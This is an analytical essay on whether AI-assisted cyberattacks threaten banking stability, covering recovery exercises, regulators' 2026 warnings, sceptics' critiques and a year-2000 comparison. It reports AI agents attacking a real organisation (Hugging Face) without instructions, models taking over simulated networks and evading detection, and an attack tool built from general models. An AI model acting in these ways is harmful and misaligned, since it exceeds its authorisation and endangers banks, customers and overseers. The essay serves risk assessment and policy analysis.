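In 2024, the ECB tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack that had got past their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire, and a sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and receive an inspection visit. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It published no list of banks that passed or failed.

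The Bank of England's 2022 test used a harder problem, corrupted data at a bank that handles retail payments. Banks were supposed to complete payments by the end of the day they were due. The results suggested that this would not always be possible after severe data corruption, and that restarting too early could spread false records to other banks. Safety may therefore require a longer outage.

Both exercises assumed the attack had succeeded, so neither measured how likely that was. Under a British programme called CBEST, hired testers attack banks' live systems using the methods of real criminals and spies. Its published findings have repeatedly included unpatched systems and overly broad access rights, the sort of weakness attackers later used in South Korea and India.

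These results are moderately reassuring about one damaged bank, but less reassuring about forty damaged at once. Each bank in the ECB's test planned its own recovery and could assume that its suppliers and outside specialists were available. Banks also know about an exercise in advance, and the people playing the attackers stop when it ends. Both tests came before Mythos and the Astra models.

### Whether the record still applies

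Past attackers were few, worked slowly and made mistakes. The Bangladesh thieves spent about a year inside the bank's network, then lost $20 million to a spelling error that an AI model would be unlikely to make. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's simulated company network in 15.4 hours. Someone who expects many AI-run attacks at once can therefore argue that banks' survival over the past ten years is weak evidence that they will survive the next five.

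Even if attackers had not changed, the record would be weak evidence about the risk of a systemic cyberattack. If the chance of one were 5% a year, ten years would still pass without one about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At that rate, the chance of at least one in the five years to the end of 2031 would be 23%. Ten years without a systemic attack is strong evidence only against very high risks, such as 30% or more a year.

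The reply is that past incidents already include speed and simultaneous failure. NotPetya destroyed data faster than any person could react, and the CrowdStrike update disabled millions of machines in little more than an hour. Banks recovered from both because they had resources such as clean backups and staff who could rebuild machines, which help regardless of who attacked or how quickly. AI mainly speeds up the stages of an attack before the damage, which makes attacks more frequent but not necessarily worse. On this view, past cases are still a fair guide to how a bank recovers from an attack, but they don't reliably show how many attacks to expect.

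This reply is convincing for isolated attacks, but more frequent attacks can also slow recovery. Suppose a country has ten specialist teams, and each needs nine days to restore a bank. If ten banks are damaged, all of them reopen after nine days. If forty are damaged, the teams don't reach the last ten until day 28, and those banks stay closed for 36 days. Companies that cannot pay wages for a month may fail even if every balance is eventually restored. AI could also shorten repairs, since the agents that write exploits can help rebuild systems and compare records, but no published exercise has tested this at many banks at once.

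Recovery also depends on whether the attacker keeps attacking. After NotPetya, no operator came back to wreck the rebuilt machines, and the CrowdStrike fault was the same everywhere and stayed fixed. In India, attackers returned to firms that had only partly repaired their systems. Banks have often recovered once the damage had stopped, but they have little experience of restoring dozens of ledgers while an intruder is still changing them.

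## Official warnings and the case that they outrun the evidence

Financial officials began warning about AI-assisted attacks in April 2026, almost six months before the first Korean bank reported a break-in. By December, central bankers and regulators had held meetings, published reports and written to governments about the danger. Some computer scientists and security specialists thought these officials, and the AI developers they relied on, were claiming more than the evidence supported.

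### The April meetings and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Within days, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Federal Reserve Chair Jay Powell and the heads of several big Wall Street banks to discuss the flaws the model had exposed. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reported that Mythos then dominated the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank.

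The officials feared harm to the world banking system, which is the fifth level of harm, but most of their evidence was Anthropic's own account. Many European regulators had not been able to test the model. One European bank executive said the threat was serious if Anthropic was right, "but it is too early to know". American banks with access knew more. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", which was evidence of flaws but not of attacks.

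Anthropic initially shared Mythos with about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let defenders look for flaws in their own software and in widely used software before attackers had an equally capable model. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

The head start was short. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on AISI's tests within weeks, and open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by four to seven months. Moody's found that firms take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already using. A four-month lead therefore gives a typical firm enough time to patch, but only if the patch is available early in that period.

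Many banks were also left without access. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In July, it reported in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that access went first mainly to US institutions and later to institutions in some EU countries. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, citing US export controls, and the ESRB considered Project Glasswing "effectively halted". Banks outside the programme still benefited when its members repaired shared software, but they could not use Mythos to search their own software for flaws.

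### The July reports

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in the *Financial Stability Report* (July 7, 2026) that frontier AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. The committee also thought the British banking system was strong, and it listed AI-assisted attacks alongside other dangers such as hedge fund borrowing and high share prices.

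Two days later, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, described the evidence in a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee. *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026) was more guarded than his warning in the spring that frontier AI could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", which City AM reported in *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*. Bailey cited AISI's tests and the 23,019 possible flaws that Anthropic reported finding in open source software, but he also described several limits, not all of which he expected to last. Success in a simulation did not prove that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target. The models had difficulty working persistently and covertly in real conditions, they could be costly to run at scale, and developers restricted access to the strongest ones.

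Some of these limits had weakened by December. Taking over AISI's Zero Energy network with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost only $168, and the attacker in South Korea had apparently used models that were on general sale. The limit on covert work has weakened less. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evading detection than its predecessor, and AISI had not published a test against staff who were watching for intruders.

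Bailey was mainly concerned with the fourth and fifth levels of harm, especially outages that hit many firms through a shared supplier. He suggested that important firms might need to be able to rebuild their systems from bare machines, or that a "stand-in facility" could provide a minimum level of service. Such a facility resembles the dormant bank that Duffie and Younger proposed in 2019.

The ESRB was more alarmed. It expected attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, although it thought defenders would probably gain more in the long run. It also believed no existing framework could fully contain the danger. Its main test evidence was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Models from late 2025 had completed 34% of it on average, and the ESRB wrote that the newest models could complete all of it. Their best runs did, but even the newer version of Mythos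 finished in only 6 of 10 attempts. The ESRB acknowledged that there was little data on how the models performed in real use.

It also described three hypothetical scenarios. In the mildest, criminals rob small banks and cryptocurrency firms, one bank fails, and worried customers move their money to larger banks. In the next, foreign intelligence services spend months inside large banks and public authorities, while the financial system keeps running. In the worst, a state attacks payment and settlement systems, spreads false information to cause panic, and leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in.

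The ESRB attached no probability to any of these scenarios. The worst one requires the state to obtain a capable model, Europe to lack a comparable one, the payment systems to miss the most serious intrusions, and their backup arrangements to fail. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 6% (0.5^4). The 50% figure is invented to illustrate how a scenario can be plausible at every step and still unlikely as a whole. Such scenarios are useful for planning exercises, but they are not evidence that an attack is coming.

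In its report, the ESRB calls a risk "systematic" if attackers hit many institutions independently, and "systemic" only if the attacks together impair the financial system. The Korean break-ins that followed were at most systematic, because the firms kept working.

In a July 20 bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues were less certain that attackers would have the advantage than the ESRB was in its report.

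None of these warnings depends on AGI. The ESRB's report and Bailey's letter never mention it. Bailey comes closest in a footnote about developers using AI to speed up parts of their own research. The officials were worried about models that already existed, so their warnings support the weak claim much more directly than the strong one.

### The Financial Stability Board's letter and the autumn

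In early August, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities called for stronger governance and more consistent supervision of AI-related cyber risk, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). The most prominent warning came at the end of that month from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 and which Bailey also chairs. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across markets.

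Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey considered this the most immediate concern for the global financial system. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, went a little further, because the concern that needs attention first may not be the one that would do the most damage. In his letter, Bailey also warned of a disorderly fall in markets, and the accompanying FSB (2026) press release mentioned heavy borrowing by investors in shares and bonds.

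According to Stanciuc, the letter cited the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence. That incident showed that AI agents could attack a real organisation without instructions to do so, but it did not involve a bank or stop any payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reported that the FSB nevertheless asked firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once. Such disruption would be harm at the fifth level. The FSB's summary of the letter refers to frontier models and does not mention AGI.

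European supervisors were still discussing the problem at the end of the year. In November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. The scores are more informative, since almost any large bank has some deficiency. On December 3, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Slow patching was also one of the main weaknesses in the autumn attacks.

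### How independent the warnings were

Stanciuc thought it notable that the IMF and the FSB had reached the same conclusion independently. But the year's many warnings overlap a great deal, which makes them weaker evidence than their number suggests. The ESRB, Bailey, and Aldasoro and colleagues all relied on AISI's tests and the developers' announcements. Some of the institutions also share leaders. Bailey leads both the Bank of England and the FSB, and Christine Lagarde, who spoke about Mythos in April, is both president of the ECB and chair of the ESRB.

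If AISI's simulations overstated the danger to real banks, all these warnings would probably overstate it too. But supervisors also have confidential information about individual banks' defences. Bailey wrote that he had drawn on this information but could describe it only in general terms. It is a reason to take the warnings seriously, although outsiders cannot check how much it adds.

### AI as normal technology

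The best-known general argument against expecting sudden harm comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like "a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take time because they will arrive through ordinary social and economic processes. They do not claim that AI is unimportant.

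The argument divides progress into three stages, which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains with an example from law. Creating a better language model is invention, building a useful legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor thought most advances in generative AI so far were inventions, with some innovation, and that diffusion was still a long way off.

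A high test score is therefore a poor guide to what happens next. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan described a "big gap between models and products" and said that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. In a newsletter post titled "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that no threshold of ability would bring sudden effects, a view Narayanan still held in 2026.

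Slow adoption is a strong objection to the argument about job losses. Before a bank replaces its loan officers, it has to choose a system, test it, satisfy regulators and reorganise the work around it. Each step takes time, which lenders can use to adjust.

This objection is weaker against the arguments about hacking, because criminals do not need a regulator's approval or a long trial period. A tool that fails nine times out of ten would be useless for processing payroll, but it might still be useful to a thief who can try it on a thousand firms. The program ARTEX shows how quickly the later stages can follow. Its developer turned general-purpose models into a working attack tool, which is innovation in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. By November, investigators had linked it to break-ins in South Korea, thefts in India and a separate espionage campaign.

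Slow diffusion may even help attackers. The ESRB lists reasons why banks cannot adopt the new tools quickly, including rules on testing changes, dependence on suppliers and old systems designed without security in mind. These are the ordinary obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and they hold back defenders more than criminals.

Still, part of the argument applies to attackers too. Stealing £20 million from a real bank takes much more than the ability to break into a simulated network. The attacker also has to understand the bank's payment system and have accounts to receive the money. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended making institutions more resilient, which is close to what Bailey asked of banks.

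### Doubts about the Mythos announcement

Other critics thought the reaction to Mythos itself was excessive, for different reasons. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security writer, expected the model's abilities to have major security implications. But *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, noted that Anthropic's announcement contained few details, which angered many observers. Outsiders could not tell how many of the flaws were serious or how much help the model had needed.

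CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won't 'Reshape Cybersecurity'*, an analysis in a trade magazine, accepted that Mythos would overhaul how people find and manage flaws, but called the sweeping claims about all of cybersecurity "overstated". The dispute was partly about business, since the writer doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI would take over the work of existing security companies, which many investors seemed to expect. Someone could share that doubt and still expect more attacks on banks.

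Ahmad (2026), who teaches information systems at West Virginia University, saw Mythos as a new case of an old pattern, in which a tool made for protection can also do harm. For Ahmad, the important question is whether defenders or attackers benefit first. Garrity of VulnCheck objected that only a tiny share of Anthropic's reported findings had become published CVEs.

The cybercrime researcher Jonathan Lusthaus (2026) described public discussion of AI as split between "hype merchants" and sceptics, and gave the reaction to Mythos as an example. The "hype merchants" include AI companies, but also independent people who are genuinely impressed.

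Not all independent analysts thought the reaction was excessive. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argued that governments should treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. It estimated that Chinese models would catch up in about seven months and warned that defenders might be unable to keep pace. The dispute in April was therefore largely about how soon attackers would have comparable tools and what they would do with them.

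### What the autumn attacks changed

Events in the autumn partly supported each side. The sceptics were right that Mythos was not unique and that most attackers would keep using familiar weaknesses. But the existence of similar models widens the danger, because restricting one model protects nobody if a criminal can do the same work with another. The Korean attacks came less than six months after the announcement, which is fast for a technology that was expected to spread slowly.

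The officials were right that several firms could suffer attacks at about the same time. The ESRB and Bailey also warned in July that banks would have to patch so often that the patches themselves could cause outages. The US bank outages in November seem to have happened this way, if the banks' explanation is correct. But nothing like the ESRB's worst scenario took place, and even its mildest one only partly matches what happened. Attackers did go after smaller lenders and cryptocurrency firms, but officials reported no bank failure, and deposits at the five largest Korean banks fell instead of rising.

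Few people publicly revised their views because of these attacks. The most explicit revision was towards less alarm. The journalist Whittaker admitted having expected the PHP flaws to lead to a wave of mass hacks, but it did not come. Patel and Erdil now expect AGI sooner, but their forecasts don't address the danger to banks. People who thought in April that Mythos would make little difference to banks should now be less confident, as should people who expected a systemic attack by the end of the year.

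### Motives on every side

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that find software flaws, so they benefit commercially when people fear those flaws. Supervisors have a different incentive, because Parliament and the press will blame them if they say nothing and a crisis follows. The Treasury Committee had already asked Bailey in writing what the Bank was doing. If, for example, silence before a crisis damages a supervisor's reputation 100 times as much as a false alarm, the supervisor has reason to warn whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 1% (1 ÷ 101). A warning from that supervisor would be consistent with a risk of 2% or of 50%.

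Critics also have a stake in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor were expanding their essay into a book when the 2026 models appeared. CRN's writer had just spent a week talking to the heads of security companies, whose products investors thought AI might replace. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

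If Anthropic would have called Mythos dangerous whether or not it was, its statement is not evidence of either danger or safety. Evidence that does not depend on the word of a company with a product to sell is more useful. Two examples are AISI's own tests of Mythos and the 271 flaws that the model found in Firefox, which Mozilla's engineers repaired.

Statements against a speaker's interest are also more informative than most. Bailey had every reason to emphasise the danger, yet he told Parliament what the tests did not prove. The CRN writer doubted the sweeping claims but still expected Mythos to change how people manage flaws, so the two positions are closer than the headlines suggest.

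### Precaution when a rare loss is very large

Officials can reply to the sceptics that it makes sense to prepare for even a small chance of disaster if the loss would be large enough.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a systemic attack would cost a country £200 billion, and better backups costing £300 million a year would halve the damage. The backups would save £100 billion if the attack happened, so they are worth buying if its yearly chance is above 0.3% (£300 million ÷ £100 billion). A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.5% and an official who puts it at 10% should both want the backups, even if they still disagree about AI.

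People often have good reason to pay more for protection than they would lose on average without it. Most households insure their homes, although premiums exceed average payouts, because few could afford to rebuild after a fire. A country that could not easily recover from a long payments failure might reasonably buy the backups even if the chance were somewhat below 0.3%.

But this reasoning does not justify every measure. If a different safeguard halved the damage at a cost of £5 billion a year, the chance would have to be above 5% for it to be worthwhile. That threshold lies between the sceptic's estimate and the official's, so they would disagree about whether to adopt the safeguard. The size of a loss cannot justify an expensive measure without an estimate of its probability. Otherwise the same argument would apply to any imaginable catastrophe, and no country can afford to prepare fully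 for all of them.

Some precautions also carry risks. Patching software faster closes flaws sooner but can cause outages. A household that keeps £300 in cash can buy food if its bank is down for a few days, and loses about £12 a year in interest at a rate of 4%. But if millions of households withdrew their savings as a precaution, they could cause banks to fail.

Deciding when to act is even harder. Bailey said in April that AI rules written too early may miss the target or distort the technology, but that if officials act too late, "things can get out of control". Precaution favours starting early with measures that are useful anyway, such as tested backups and a second way to pay. It gives much less guidance on whether to restrict the models themselves. The case for precaution is also not evidence that AGI or a banking collapse is likely.

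### The year-2000 problem

The last worldwide warning about bank software was that many programs could mistake the year 2000 for 1900, because programmers in the twentieth century had often stored years as two digits to save memory. A loan program might calculate a hundred years of negative interest, or a card terminal might reject a valid card. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing such code, at a cost usually estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars. The US Federal Reserve stocked extra banknotes in case people rushed to withdraw cash.

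Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some card terminals in British shops had failed a few days earlier, and scattered faults appeared elsewhere, but banks kept working. Many people concluded that the danger was a myth, while many of the programmers who did the repairs thought they had prevented a disaster.

The small number of failures doesn't show whether the repairs prevented many more. Ten serious failures, for example, could remain because programmers prevented 990 out of 1,000, or because only ten were ever on the way and the repairs achieved nothing. Places that prepared less can help separate these explanations. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent comparatively little and had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But those countries also used software that companies abroad had repaired, so they benefited from preparations they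 had not paid for.

Tests in which programmers set a computer's clock forward to 2000 gave better evidence. Some programs failed, so the fault was real, though people could still exaggerate its likely consequences. The AI case is similar. Nobody seriously doubts that Mythos and later models find real flaws, but there is dispute about how much harm would follow if banks repaired those flaws more slowly.

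South Korea may already have the data to help answer this. The Financial Services Commission found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 firms, and attackers got into 16 firms, but the commission has not published how many firms are in both groups. If all 16 were among the 555, and the deficiencies made no difference, about four of the 16 should be among the 130 (16 × 130 ÷ 555). If 14 or 15 were, that would be good evidence that preparation works. The comparison is fair only if inspectors recorded each firm's condition before the attack, since a break-in gives them a reason to look harder.

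The year-2000 problem was easier because the fault did not adapt when programmers repaired it, whereas attackers who find one route closed can look for another. The problem also had a date, so everyone knew when to check whether the warnings had come true. Without such a date, officials can keep saying that the attack is still to come, while sceptics cite the quiet so far as proof that they are right.
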